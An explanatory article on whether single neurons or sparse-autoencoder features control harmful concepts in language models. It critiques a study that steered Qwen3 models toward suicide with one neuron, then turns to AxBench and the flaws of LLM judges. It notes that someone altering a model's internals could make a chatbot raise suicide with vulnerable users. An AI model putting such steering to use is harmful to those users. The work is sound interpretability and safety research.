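# Whether single neurons or features control harmful concepts in language models

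## Neurons, features and what "localised" means

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it computes hundreds of thousands of intermediate numbers. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what those numbers do. Researchers can test what a number does by changing it while the model is writing and looking at how the text changes. They have done this for harmless subjects such as weddings and bridges, and for toxic language, self-harm, deception and knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

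Researchers want to know whether a harmful concept is located in a small, identifiable part of a language model's network. If it is, a developer could monitor that part for warning signs or switch it off, and anyone else with access to the model's internals could switch it on. If the concept is spread across the whole network, monitoring it or switching it on or off would not be easy. Papers on the subject often describe a concept as "localised", but the word covers several different claims, some of them much weaker than they sound.

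### The residual stream and the feed-forward layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which stack many layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stack in terms of a residual stream, a vector (list of numbers) that the model keeps for each token. The vector starts as a learned code for the token, and each layer reads it, computes something from it and adds the result back in. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the starting code and everything the layers have added so far, and a contribution stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, the model compares the stream with a vector for each token in its vocabulary and gives high probability to the tokens that match well.

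Attention layers alternate with feed-forward layers, also called MLP layers. Attention layers move information between token positions, while feed-forward layers work on each position separately. Feed-forward layers consist of neurons, typically four times as many per layer as the residual stream has entries. Even small models have many neurons in total. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) give between 229,376 and 350,208 for models of roughly two to four billion parameters.

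A toy case shows what one neuron does. Suppose the stream had only three entries and stood at (2, 1, 0). The neuron has input weights, say (1, 1, 0). Multiplying entry by entry and summing gives 2 + 1 + 0 = 3. An activation function then pushes negative results to about zero and lets positive ones through, so the neuron's activation is 3. The neuron also has an output vector, say (0, 1, −1), which stays fixed once training ends. It adds its activation times that vector to the stream:

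(2, 1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1, −1) = (2, 4, −3)

The neuron always adds in the same direction, but the amount depends on its activation at each token. It adds nothing when the activation is 0 and (0, 10, −10) when the activation is 10.

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) write the layer's output as a sum of its neurons' contributions, FFN(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + …. Each m is a neuron's activation and each v is its output vector, which they call a "value vector". Recent models compute the activations in a slightly more elaborate way, but the sum has the same form.

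The formula also shows how a neuron can make particular words more likely. Let the vocabulary vector for "boat" be (0, 1, 0) and the one for "car" (0, 0, 1). The toy neuron raises the score of "boat" from 1 to 4 and lowers that of "car" from 0 to −3. A word's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score, so the neuron multiplies the weight of "boat" by e³, about 20, and divides that of "car" by the same factor. This is exact only if the stream is converted directly into vocabulary scores. In a real model, later layers also process the altered stream, so the effect of an early neuron is hard to predict from its output vector alone.

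### Why one neuron can respond to several things

Neurons are a natural place to look for concepts. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) explain in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* that the activation function acts on each neuron separately, which gives training some reason to align concepts with individual neurons. Training has no such reason to align concepts with individual entries of the residual stream, because rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads or writes it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

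Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron like this is called polysemantic, and one that responds to a single concept is called monosemantic. Researchers still disagree about how many concepts a typical neuron represents.

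The usual explanation for why one neuron fires for several concepts is superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions if it gives each concept a direction almost at right angles to the rest. For example, five concepts fit into two dimensions as five arrows spaced evenly round a circle, 72 degrees apart. These directions interfere with each other. When one arrow is on, its neighbours appear to be on at about 0.31 of its strength (the cosine of 72 degrees). A threshold can filter out small amounts of interference. If each concept is rare in text, two of them seldom occur together, so interference adds little to the network's total error. Each neuron in such a network contributes to several directions, so it fires for several concepts.

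*Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, which researchers observe, from superposition, which is one theory of why it happens. Bricken and colleagues give a calculation in which a neuron becomes polysemantic without superposition. Suppose there are four equally common contexts, A to D, each followed by a different token, and a single neuron that either fires or stays silent. If the neuron fires only on A, the model can predict A's token with certainty but must split its probability among three tokens in the other contexts, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron that fires on two contexts.

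### Features from a sparse autoencoder

If concepts lie along directions that no single neuron matches, a researcher has to find the directions some other way. The most common tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, much simpler network that learns to rewrite the first one's activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, set theirs up as follows. An encoder takes the activation vector x and computes an activation f for each entry in the dictionary, most of them zero. A decoder then tries to rebuild x:

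x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each d is a learned direction and b is a constant. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the size of the f values. The penalty makes the result sparse. Without it, the autoencoder could use thousands of entries for every token, and none would have to be meaningful. The dictionary has far more entries than the original vector has components. Templeton and colleagues trained versions with about 1, 4 and 34 million entries.

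A feature is an entry in the dictionary, with its direction and its activation, though many papers also use the word loosely for any property of text that a network represents. The sum over features has the same form as the sum over neurons, but a neuron is part of the model, while a feature is part of an approximate description of it. An autoencoder with a different dictionary size or penalty would produce a different description. Bricken and colleagues leave open whether networks really consist of features or whether features are only a "convenient post-hoc description".

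### Steering

Steering means changing a model's activations while it generates text in order to change the output, without changing the weights or the prompt. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) do this by adding a vector to the residual stream at one layer. They get the vector by running the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracting one set of activations from the other. Before adding the vector, they multiply it by a number that sets the strength of the intervention. Other papers call this number the dose, the coefficient or the multiplier.

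Researchers usually intervene on a single neuron or feature by adding a constant to its activation or by fixing the activation at a value. If the toy neuron's activation is 3 on one token and 0 on another, adding 4 gives 7 and 4, and moves the stream by (0, 4, −4) on both tokens. Fixing the activation at 7, which Templeton and colleagues call clamping, gives 7 on both, so it moves the stream further on the second token. Fixing it at 0 turns the neuron off. Adding a constant cannot do that reliably, because the amount to subtract differs from token to token.

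Changing a feature takes an extra step because features are not part of the model. The researcher runs the encoder to measure how active the feature is, subtracts that value from the desired one, multiplies the feature's direction by the result, and adds this to the model's activations.

### Four claims behind one word

In its weakest sense, "localised" means that a unit is selective, firing on the concept and rarely on anything else. Bricken and colleagues check whether the concept is usually present when the feature is on, and whether the feature is usually on when the concept is present. They and Templeton and colleagues call the first property "specificity", which is unfortunate because other authors use that word for the effects of an intervention. Selectivity is only a correlation. As Le and Li (2026) write in *CRANE*, "Activation does not imply functional necessity." Bricken and colleagues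 also raise a concern specific to features. The autoencoder is trained only on activations, so in principle it could pick up a regularity in the training text that the model doesn't use.

A unit is sufficient if turning it up is enough to bring the concept into the output. Work on circuits, the groups of components behind a behaviour, often defines sufficiency differently. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), a component is sufficient if swapping its activations between two matched sentences swaps the model's predictions. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) tests whether a prediction survives when nearly all the other neurons in the chosen layers are switched off. As a check, it also switches off the candidate neurons. If the prediction still survives, it didn't depend on the neurons in those layers,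 so passing the first test is not evidence that the candidates are sufficient. Steering leaves the rest of the network running, so a unit can pass even when other parts contribute most of the computation. Researchers also often push activations far beyond their normal range, which can show what the unit is able to cause, but that may not be what it ordinarily does.

A unit is necessary if turning it off removes the concept. Turning it off can mean setting its activation to zero or to its average. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) slightly prefer the average because zero has no special meaning for a network. Removing any large set of units does some damage, so Li and Subramani compare the loss with the loss from removing a random set of the same size and make-up.

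An intervention is specific if it changes the target and little else. Le and Li, who look for neurons tied to particular languages, measure this by dividing the damage to the target language by the sum of that damage and the worst damage to any other language. The result is close to 1 if only the target language is damaged and about 0.5 if another language is damaged just as much. Li and Subramani instead keep the task fixed and test whether removing its own circuit damages performance more than removing the circuits of other tasks.

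These four properties can come apart completely. Imagine a small model that writes holiday postcards, and let the concept be rain.

| Neuron | Fires on | Turned up | Turned off | Property |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Rain only | No change, because no later layer uses its output | No change | Selective |
| B | Rain, taxes, football | Every postcard mentions rain and slips into French | Rain still appears, by another route | Sufficient |
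| C | Every word | No extra rain | All the text turns to gibberish, rain included | Necessary |
| D | Rain, taxes, football | Wet postcards get wetter, dry ones stay dry | Rain gets lighter, nothing else changes | Specific |

Each neuron has exactly one of the properties, so none of the four implies any other.

The example is artificial, but its mechanisms are not unusual. Neuron C illustrates Li and Subramani's point that part of a circuit may be critical for one task only because it is critical for every task. The difference between B and C comes from how components combine, which Heimersheim and Nanda explain with logic gates. If an output needs two components at once (an AND gate), turning off either one removes the output, but turning up only one doesn't produce it. If either component is enough (an OR gate), turning up one produces the output, but turning off only one doesn't remove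 it. Real networks also contain backup components, which do little until the usual ones are disrupted and then partly replace them, so a removal test understates the importance of a unit that has a backup.

Heimersheim and Nanda give another hypothetical example, in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into "Prize". Restoring that neuron's activation is enough to recover the answer, because the activation already reflects the earlier steps. But the attention head and both input words are also necessary. Someone who tested only for sufficiency would find one neuron and might conclude that it contained all the knowledge, when it is only the last step.

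### Topic, disposition and knowledge

"Harmful" needs the same care, because experiments apply it to at least three different things.

A topic is what a text is about. A leaflet from a suicide-prevention charity and a message urging someone to hurt themselves share a topic, and a unit that tracks the topic might well fire on both. A disposition is a way of acting, such as deceiving or abusing the user. It can appear without a dangerous topic, since a model could give gardening advice designed to kill the plants. Knowledge means facts or procedures that would help someone do harm. A model can have such knowledge without showing it, as when it refuses a request, and a courteous model can still reveal it.

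Templeton and colleagues give a similar warning about the features they found for lying and other dangerous behaviour. Knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different, and finding a feature for lying does not show which of them it represents.

So evidence about one of the three need not carry over to the others. Suppose that turning up a neuron makes a model write about poisons. Adding a fixed amount to the neuron's activation pushes the residual stream in the same direction by the same amount at every token, which may be enough to make chemistry vocabulary more likely. But a working procedure needs different content at each step, in the right order, and the rest of the network would have to supply that because a constant push cannot. The experiment would show that the neuron can steer the model toward the topic, but it would provide almost no evidence about where the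 knowledge is stored.

Removing a unit raises a similar problem. A model that stops mentioning poisons when a unit is off may still pick the right answer in a multiple-choice test on them, or give the facts when someone phrases the question differently. Dispositions are probably the hardest to identify from text alone, because a model that starts to write like a villain may have become hostile to its user or may have switched to fiction. Any method for scoring steered text has to account for these ambiguities. Counting alarming words would give the charity's leaflet and the message urging self-harm the same result.

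## One neuron and the topic of suicide in three Qwen3 models

In May 2026 Kazemi, Chegini and Safi reported that turning up a single neuron could make a language model write about suicide when the user had asked for something harmless, such as a poem about the ocean. They studied three models from Qwen3, a family that Alibaba has released for anyone to download and modify. The models have about 1.7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and their neuron counts range from roughly 170,000 to 700,000.

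The experiment gives fairly good evidence that one neuron can be enough to bring a topic into the text. Kazemi and colleagues take the result as evidence for the broader claim that single neurons "encode the harmful knowledge itself", which the experiment does not show.

### Picking a neuron by what it fires on

Kazemi and colleagues searched passages from the Pile, a large public collection of web pages, books, court records and other writing, for those on which individual neurons had their most extreme activations. For some neurons, these passages were mostly about suicide or self-harm. They chose one such neuron in each model. They do not report how many neurons they looked at, or whether they tried others that failed.

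The paper lists fifteen passages for each chosen neuron. Almost all refer to a suicide, and they come from sources such as news stories, biographies, public-health statistics, court opinions and a description of a museum's collection. A few are first-person accounts of depression. None of the passages gives instructions. Six or seven appear in all three lists, so the three neurons seem to respond to much the same thing. They look selective for the topic of suicide, which comes up in plenty of writing that is not harmful.

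Lists like these cover only the top of a neuron's activation range, though. A neuron might fire most strongly on suicide and moderately on hospitals, grief, or something unrelated, and its top fifteen passages wouldn't show the weaker responses. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider et al., 2026) allows for this by assigning concepts to ranges of a neuron's activation instead of to the whole neuron. It reports that intervening within a range does less damage to other concepts than masking the neuron entirely.

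A strong association with a concept also doesn't guarantee any influence on the output. In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) ranked individual numbers in a model's attention layers by how much they should help it translate English into French. Even among the top sixteen, some lowered the correct word's score when increased. So Kazemi and colleagues could use the passages only to find candidates, which they still had to test by intervening on them.

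### Turning the neuron up

They added a constant to the neuron's activation at every token of the prompt and the answer, then repeated this with larger constants. Neurons in recent models can have negative activations, and in the 8-billion-parameter model, the neuron's activation goes below zero on passages about suicide, so "turning up" that neuron means pushing its activation further below zero.

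This constant push probably doesn't have to contribute much, because the model relies mostly on its ordinary ability to write stories. Once a character has died by suicide, the model will tend to keep the rest of the story consistent with that, as it would with any other event.

Each model answered 20 prompts unrelated to harm, including requests for a poem about the ocean and a three-sentence story. The models always chose the most probable next token, so each prompt produced one answer at each strength. This makes the results easier to reproduce but doesn't show how much the answers would vary under the random sampling that chatbots normally use.

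### Three questions about each answer

To grade the answers, Kazemi and colleagues used an LLM judge, which is a language model with written instructions for scoring text. Theirs was a version of Anthropic's Claude. It answered three yes-or-no questions about each text:

- Does it mention the concept?
- Is it coherent, meaning grammatical, logically ordered and readable?
- Is it relevant, meaning that it does what the prompt asked for?

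Checking whether a text mentions a concept is not enough, because the text can mention it and still be incoherent. Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) give an example in *TopK Language Models*. They trained small models that keep only a few entries of the residual stream active in most layers, then increased single entries associated with work, history, science and numbers. When they increased the entry for numbers, the model continued "Once upon a time" with a jumble of number words.

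The relevance question identifies text that is fluent but off topic. For example, under its instructions, the judge should mark a well-constructed story about suicide as coherent but not relevant if the request was for a love story.

Kazemi and colleagues used the judge's marks to count prompts in three increasingly strict ways. The first count includes every prompt with an answer that mentions suicide. The second requires the answer to be coherent as well, and the third also requires it to be relevant.

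At high strengths, nearly all 20 prompts had led to a mention of suicide, and most had led to an answer that was also coherent and relevant. Kazemi and colleagues observe that the models tended to work the topic into their answers instead of breaking down. This is the most interesting part of the result, because a damaged model may produce alarming words but is much less likely to produce an alarming story of the kind and length the user requested.

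### A count that can only go up

The counts are cumulative over strengths. A prompt is counted from the lowest strength at which it works, even if it fails at a higher one. A score of 15 out of 20 at a given strength would therefore mean that 15 prompts had each worked at that strength or a lower one.

The difference can be large. In this invented example, "works" means that the answer passes all three tests:

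| Prompt | Weak | Medium | Strong | Very strong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poem | Works | Works | Gibberish | Gibberish |
| Story | Works | Gibberish | Gibberish | Gibberish |
| Letter | No mention | Works | Gibberish | Gibberish |
| Recipe | No mention | No mention | Works | Gibberish |
| Travel plan | No mention | No mention | Works | Gibberish |
| **Prompts that work at this strength** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
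| **Cumulative count** | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

No single strength works for more than two of the five prompts, but the cumulative count reaches five. It remains five at the last strength, where every answer is gibberish.

The gap in the real experiment could be much smaller, but a cumulative curve can't show whether it is. If most prompts worked over wide, overlapping ranges of strengths, the cumulative count would be close to the best result at a single strength.

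Trying many strengths also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose it wrongly finds a mention in 5% of answers, which would add about one prompt in 20 at a single strength. Over 20 strengths, if the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false mention for a given prompt would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, which is roughly 13 prompts out of 20 with no real effect. The true figure would be lower because answers at neighbouring strengths resemble each other, so the errors wouldn't be independent. But testing more strengths can only add false mentions to the count. The stricter counts would rule out few of these errors, since a false mention in an otherwise normal answer also passes the tests for coherence and relevance.

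Trying several strengths makes sense for tuning each neuron. Liu (2026) points out in *Leverage Is Not Reach* that text collapses once the push is too large relative to the residual stream, so a fixed strength can make a neuron look merely destructive when a better-chosen one would have controlled the output. Ernst and colleagues also found that the best strength varied a lot from neuron to neuron. But the cumulative count in effect tunes the strength for each prompt. Kazemi and colleagues could have used some of the prompts to choose one strength per model and reported the result on the rest.

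The paper counts a prompt as a success if any of the tested strengths works on it. That is a reasonable measure for someone who can retry as often as they like, but it isn't the success rate of an intervention whose strength is fixed in advance.

### What counts as a mention

The judge's instructions define a mention as any reference to suicide, even an indirect one, and list metaphors for death among the examples. Many ordinary poems about the ocean include drowned sailors, and the judge might well count one as a mention of suicide.

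The judge's instructions name the concept and state that someone amplified an internal feature while the model was writing. A human grader with this information would be more likely to find what the experimenter hoped for, and a language model may be too. Kazemi and colleagues give no separate error rate for the judge on answers from the unmodified models.

The judge also rated how prominent the concept was: none, subtle, moderate or dominant. The counts do not use these ratings, so a single dark metaphor counts the same as a story entirely about suicide. Counting only "moderate" and "dominant" cases would have been more convincing and needed no new experiments.

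The relevance test is easier to pass on some prompts than on others. A request for a three-sentence story leaves the subject open, so a story about suicide fulfils it. It would be harder to work suicide into an explanation of photosynthesis and still answer the request. The two altered answers that Kazemi and colleagues print are a story and a poem.

### How much 20 prompts can establish

Even a perfect score on 20 prompts would leave a fair amount of uncertainty. The usual formula for the standard error of a success rate p over n trials, √(p(1 − p)/n), gives zero when p is 1, so an error bar based on it would vanish, making the result look certain when it isn't. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, show that this happens in practice on a benchmark of 20 questions, and they recommend other methods for tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

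Twenty successes out of 20 are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 83%. If an intervention works on a fraction r of all harmless prompts, the chance that it works on 20 in a row is r²⁰. The conventional exact 95% interval excludes values of r that make this chance less than 2.5%, and solving r²⁰ = 0.025 gives r ≈ 0.83. The Wilson interval, one of the methods that Bowyer and colleagues prefer, gives a lower bound of about 84%.

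Lower scores give wider intervals. With 19 successes, the lower limit is about 75%. "Most" is even less precise, because it could mean as few as 11 out of 20, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 32% to 77%. These figures also assume that the 20 prompts are a random sample of harmless requests, and a short list that researchers compiled for an experiment may not be.

These calculations don't account for how the neurons were chosen. Kazemi and colleagues tested 20 prompts per model but only three neurons in total, and they selected all three because they looked promising.

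### No control neurons and no test of turning the neuron off

Kazemi and colleagues report no control neurons for this experiment. The obvious control would be to push randomly chosen neurons equally hard and score the answers with the same judge and the same cumulative count. Random neurons can have some effect of their own, as Chawla and Dhiman (2026) found in *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models* when they made a later Qwen model act more distant.

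The missing control casts more doubt on the size of the effect than on its existence. Pushing a random neuron might make a poem gloomy or garbled, but it would be very odd if pushing random neurons in three models led to mentions of suicide in reply to nearly every harmless prompt.

Kazemi and colleagues also did not test what happens when the suicide neuron is switched off, so there is no evidence on whether it is necessary for the topic. They could have tested this with prompts where the subject comes up naturally, such as a request to summarise *Romeo and Juliet* or to explain what a crisis line does. The case for calling the topic localised would be much stronger if the model had started to avoid the subject or get it wrong, whereas unchanged answers would have shown that the neuron is not necessary.

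There is also no evidence that the intervention is specific to suicide. The judge checked only for that topic, so the counts can't show whether turning up the neuron also introduced illness, violence or religion. Kazemi and colleagues did not test whether the intervention made the models worse at other tasks.

The experiment may also reveal only a limited amount about the neuron's normal role. In one of the printed examples, the added constant was larger than the highest activation listed for that neuron on text from the Pile.

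### A topic rather than knowledge

If better controls fully confirmed the result, it would show that one neuron is sufficient to bring the topic of suicide into an answer. That would matter both for understanding how these models work and for safety. Someone able to alter a model's internals could make a chatbot bring up suicide with people who had asked for a poem, which could hurt a vulnerable user even if the model revealed no dangerous information.

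A story in which a character dies by suicide mentions the concept but may contain no harmful knowledge that a reader could use. The judge of the poems and stories did not have to decide whether they contained information that would help someone do harm. The judge does have to decide this in the other half of the paper, which is about single neurons that affect whether a model refuses harmful requests. Liu measured mention of the concept and harmful knowledge separately in a related setting and found that changing one neuron can lead to fluent, on-task text with no actionable content.

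The passages that Kazemi and colleagues used to find the neurons give a reason to doubt that the neurons store much knowledge. The passages concern different people, countries and centuries, and the neuron fires strongly on all of them. Its activation can therefore indicate that the text is about suicide, but not who died, when, or what the public-health figures were, so the model must get those details from elsewhere. The neuron might help the model retrieve them, but testing that would mean turning it off and checking whether the model loses facts about suicide while keeping comparable facts about other subjects.

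The counts also do not establish a disposition, because they include every mention regardless of intent. Chawla and Dhiman encountered this difference between topic and disposition when they tested a published one-neuron recipe called "Partner". It inserted words such as "partner" into a chatbot's replies but did not produce the way of relating to the user that they wanted.

Kazemi and colleagues are more careful in their claims about how widely the result applies than in their claims about knowledge. They call the experiment a proof of concept and leave open whether other harmful concepts or model families have neurons like these. Their abstract mentions seven models from two families, but the suicide experiment covers only three models from one family.

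Results may well differ for other topics. *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) reports experiments on models that send each token through a few of many sub-networks. Changing which sub-networks are used can steer the text toward a topic. The effect was strong for religion and money, weak for law, and unreliable for medicine, food, travel and emotion. If the effect of single neurons also varies by topic, a search across ten harmful topics might find a neuron that works for only some of them.

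## How steered text is scored: AxBench and later tests

One topic and 20 prompts are too few to show how often steering works, or which method works best. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares methods on 500 concepts, using two of Google's Gemma-2 models with about 2 and 9 billion parameters. The concepts are general rather than specifically harmful, so the results are not direct evidence about harmful content. But steering a model toward a harmful topic raises the same scoring problems, and researchers have argued about them most openly in connection with AxBench.

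The model must work a concept into its answer to an unrelated request, for example by mentioning baseball while explaining how to remove a stain. The requests come from Alpaca-Eval, a public collection of instructions for chatbots. A judge model from OpenAI's GPT-4o family gives each answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. These scores correspond roughly to mention, relevance and coherence in the suicide experiment.

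### One zero cancels the rest

AxBench combines the three marks with a harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

If the steering has no effect and the model writes a good guide to removing stains, the text gets 2 for the instruction, 2 for fluency and 0 for the concept. A plain average would give it 1.33 out of 2 even though the steering failed. The harmonic mean is 0, because its denominator grows without limit as any score approaches zero.

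An answer with marks of 2, 1 and 1 has the same arithmetic mean, 1.33, as one with marks of 2, 2 and 0. But its harmonic mean is 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 1) = 1.2, while the other's is 0, so an answer that partly succeeds on every count scores higher than one that fails completely on one.

With these marks, a single answer can only score 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. SAE features averaged 0.165 over both models. Since every nonzero score is at least 1, at most 16.5% of their answers scored above zero. Prompting averaged 0.894, and since no answer can score above 2, at least 44.7% of its answers scored above zero.

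For the prompting test, a language model wrote an instruction to include the concept, and the steered model received that instruction along with the request. Two trained methods scored in between. LoReFT, which trains a small edit to the model's activations, averaged 0.741. ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, learns one direction per concept from example texts and averaged 0.543.

Prompting's high score is little evidence about whether a concept is localised, because a prompt can affect the whole network. ReFT-r1 is more informative because, like the SAE features, it pushes the model along a single direction, yet it scored more than three times as high. So pushing along one direction can introduce a concept fairly often, and the SAE features probably did badly because their directions or strengths were wrong. But ReFT-r1's success doesn't show that the model normally uses the direction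 it learned, since training selected that direction for its effect on the output.

### Features that detect and features that write

Each concept in AxBench had an SAE feature with a matching label. People usually label features from the text that activates them. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that such labels are a poor way to choose a feature for steering, because a feature that detects a concept in the input may do little to put it in the output.

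Each feature gets two scores. Both use a list of the 20 tokens whose vocabulary vectors best match the feature's direction, the same comparison made with "boat" and "car" for the toy neuron. The input score is the share of the tokens that activate the feature most strongly that appear on this list. For the output score, the model is given a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and the feature is turned up. The score is high if a token from the list then becomes a very probable next word.

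One feature that fires on the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. At a high strength, it made the model repeat "school", as if continuing a text that ended in "primary". A feature for hair had an output score of 0.81 and an input score of zero. When it was steered at a well-chosen strength, the model wrote a readable sentence about a girl with messy hair, and at a higher strength it repeated the word "hair".

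Arad and colleagues measured 100 features in every layer of both Gemma-2 models. Features in the first half of the network tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third tended to show the reverse. Few features scored high on both. If this holds for neurons too, selecting units by what activates them, as in the suicide experiment, will yield many that have no useful effect when a researcher changes their activation.

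They then returned to AxBench, steering only with features that had high output scores. The table gives results for the larger model at the two layers that Wu and colleagues had tested. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, trains small additions to a model's weights. The difference of means is the direction from the average activation on texts without the concept to the average on texts with it.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
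| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference of means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE features, original test | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun without filtering | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, rerun with high output scores only | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but they measure it from the original test. Scores were already higher in their own rerun, before any filtering. Compared with that rerun, filtering raised scores by 86% at layer 20 and only 21% at layer 31.

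Filtering also removes concepts from the average if their features have low output scores, while the figures for prompting and the trained methods still cover all 500 concepts. The remaining concepts may be easier for every method. Rescoring the other methods on just those concepts would have shown whether they are.

In a separate experiment, Arad and colleagues checked that filtering did more than shrink the sample. They counted how often tokens from a feature's list appeared in short steered texts. Keeping only the features with the highest output scores raised the count from around 0.5–0.6 per text to 1.1–1.4, whereas keeping random subsets of the same size made no significant difference. The random subsets are a sensible control, but the test is partly circular because the same list of tokens defines both the output score and success. The AxBench result is better evidence because its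 judge scores the text for the concept, not for tokens from the list.

Later work disagrees about how much the output score matters. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts. A feature might get the label "baseball" if it is active through much of the text in posts with that tag and seldom in others. Steering with these features scored close to the LoRA figure on AxBench's scale, though still below prompting. They also used the output score as a filter, but the results were only modestly worse when they skipped it and chose features purely by what activates them.

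One possible explanation is that a feature that stays active through a whole post tracks the subject of the text, and so influences what comes next more than a feature that fires on one word. Jørgensen and Hansen also tuned the steering strength for each feature separately. Their labels may also have been easier to work with, since scores for prompting rose as well.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that, across several methods and tasks, the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour are not the best ones for steering. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose ordinary neurons by both what makes them fire and what they contribute to the output, and found that these neurons steered about as well as trained methods. Using both kinds of information seems safest. A low score for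 one feature is weak evidence that a concept has no good steering direction.

### Measuring coherence without a judge

Using a language model to score thousands of texts costs money, and its scores can be wrong. A cheaper option is to compute coherence from the text itself, commonly with perplexity or the share of distinct word pairs, but either measure can be badly misleading on its own.

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. The model assigns a probability p to each token given the ones before it, and the perplexity is the exponential of the average of −ln p. If every token has a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10. Garbled text has a high perplexity because its tokens are improbable, so researchers usually treat a low value as a sign of fluency.

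Repetitive text is an exception. If a text is the word "hair" ten times, the first might have a probability of 0.01 and the second 0.05, but a language model soon predicts the repetition, so the other eight might have, say, 0.9 each. The average of −ln p is then (4.61 + 3.00 + 8 × 0.105) / 10 ≈ 0.84, and the perplexity is about 2.3. By this measure, the repeated word is far more fluent than an ordinary sentence with a perplexity of 10.

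Counting distinct word pairs detects this repetition. Ten words contain nine neighbouring pairs, and here all nine are "hair hair", so the share of distinct pairs is 1/9, or 0.11. In the ten-word sentence "The boat left the harbour before the rain had started", all nine pairs are different, so the share is 1. The same words scrambled into gibberish, "rain the had before harbour boat the started left the", also have a share of 1, but perplexity would catch the problem. The share of distinct pairs also falls as a text gets longer, because common pairs such as "of the" recur, so only texts of similar length can be compared fairly.

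Arad and colleagues ran into this problem when they tuned the strength for each feature. They looked for the strength with the best ratio of concept words to perplexity, but a text that repeats one concept word scores well on both. They therefore excluded any strength that averaged more than three concept words per text of up to 20 tokens.

Neither measure uses the prompt, so neither can detect a fluent answer that is off topic. Measuring relevance requires a human or LLM judge, or at least some comparison between the answer and the request.

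### What LLM judges get wrong

Jørgensen and Hansen read some of their steered texts and found several that were about the labelled concept, or something very close to it, but had received a concept mark of 0. In AxBench, a mistaken 0 for the concept reduces the whole score to 0. An answer that deserved 1 for the concept and 2 for each of the other two marks would fall from 1.5 to 0, while a plain average would fall only from 1.67 to 1.33.

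Errors like this might also affect some methods more than others. A prompted model is given the name of the concept and will tend to use it, while a steered model may write about the same subject in other words. A judge that looks for the name would favour prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen tested for such a bias in a small trial with Danish undergraduates. The students gave somewhat higher marks than the LLM judge on some scales, but the researchers found no clear evidence that the judge favoured any method. The trial was too small to rule out such a bias.

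AxBench scores also appear hard to reproduce. For SAE features at layer 31 without filtering, Wu and colleagues got 0.140, and Arad and colleagues got 0.387 with what should have been the same method. Arad and colleagues suggest that they may have drawn different instructions, or that the external judge may be unstable.

Chance variation in the instructions drawn is unlikely to explain the gap of 0.247. Scores lie between 0 and 2, so with a mean of 0.387 their standard deviation is at most √(0.387 × 1.613) ≈ 0.79, which gives a standard error of at most 0.035 over 500 concepts. Something systematic probably differed, such as the version of the judge or a detail of how the steering was applied. The gap is larger than the one between LoRA and ReFT-r1 at the same layer, so comparing scores from different papers is risky.

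Judges can also be too generous. Bas and Novak (2025) warn in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* that their judge may reward a trait for being easy to detect, so a caricature could score higher than a subtle, realistic version. This matters particularly for dispositions such as deceptiveness, because a model that declares its bad intentions in every sentence is easier to mark as deceptive than one that quietly misleads the user, though the second is closer to what people worry about.

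To help with all of these problems, researchers can have people score a sample of the same texts and report how often the judge's scores match theirs. They can also mix in unlabeled answers from the unmodified model, since any concept the judge detects in those answers did not come from the steering.

### Good at dispositions, poor at knowledge

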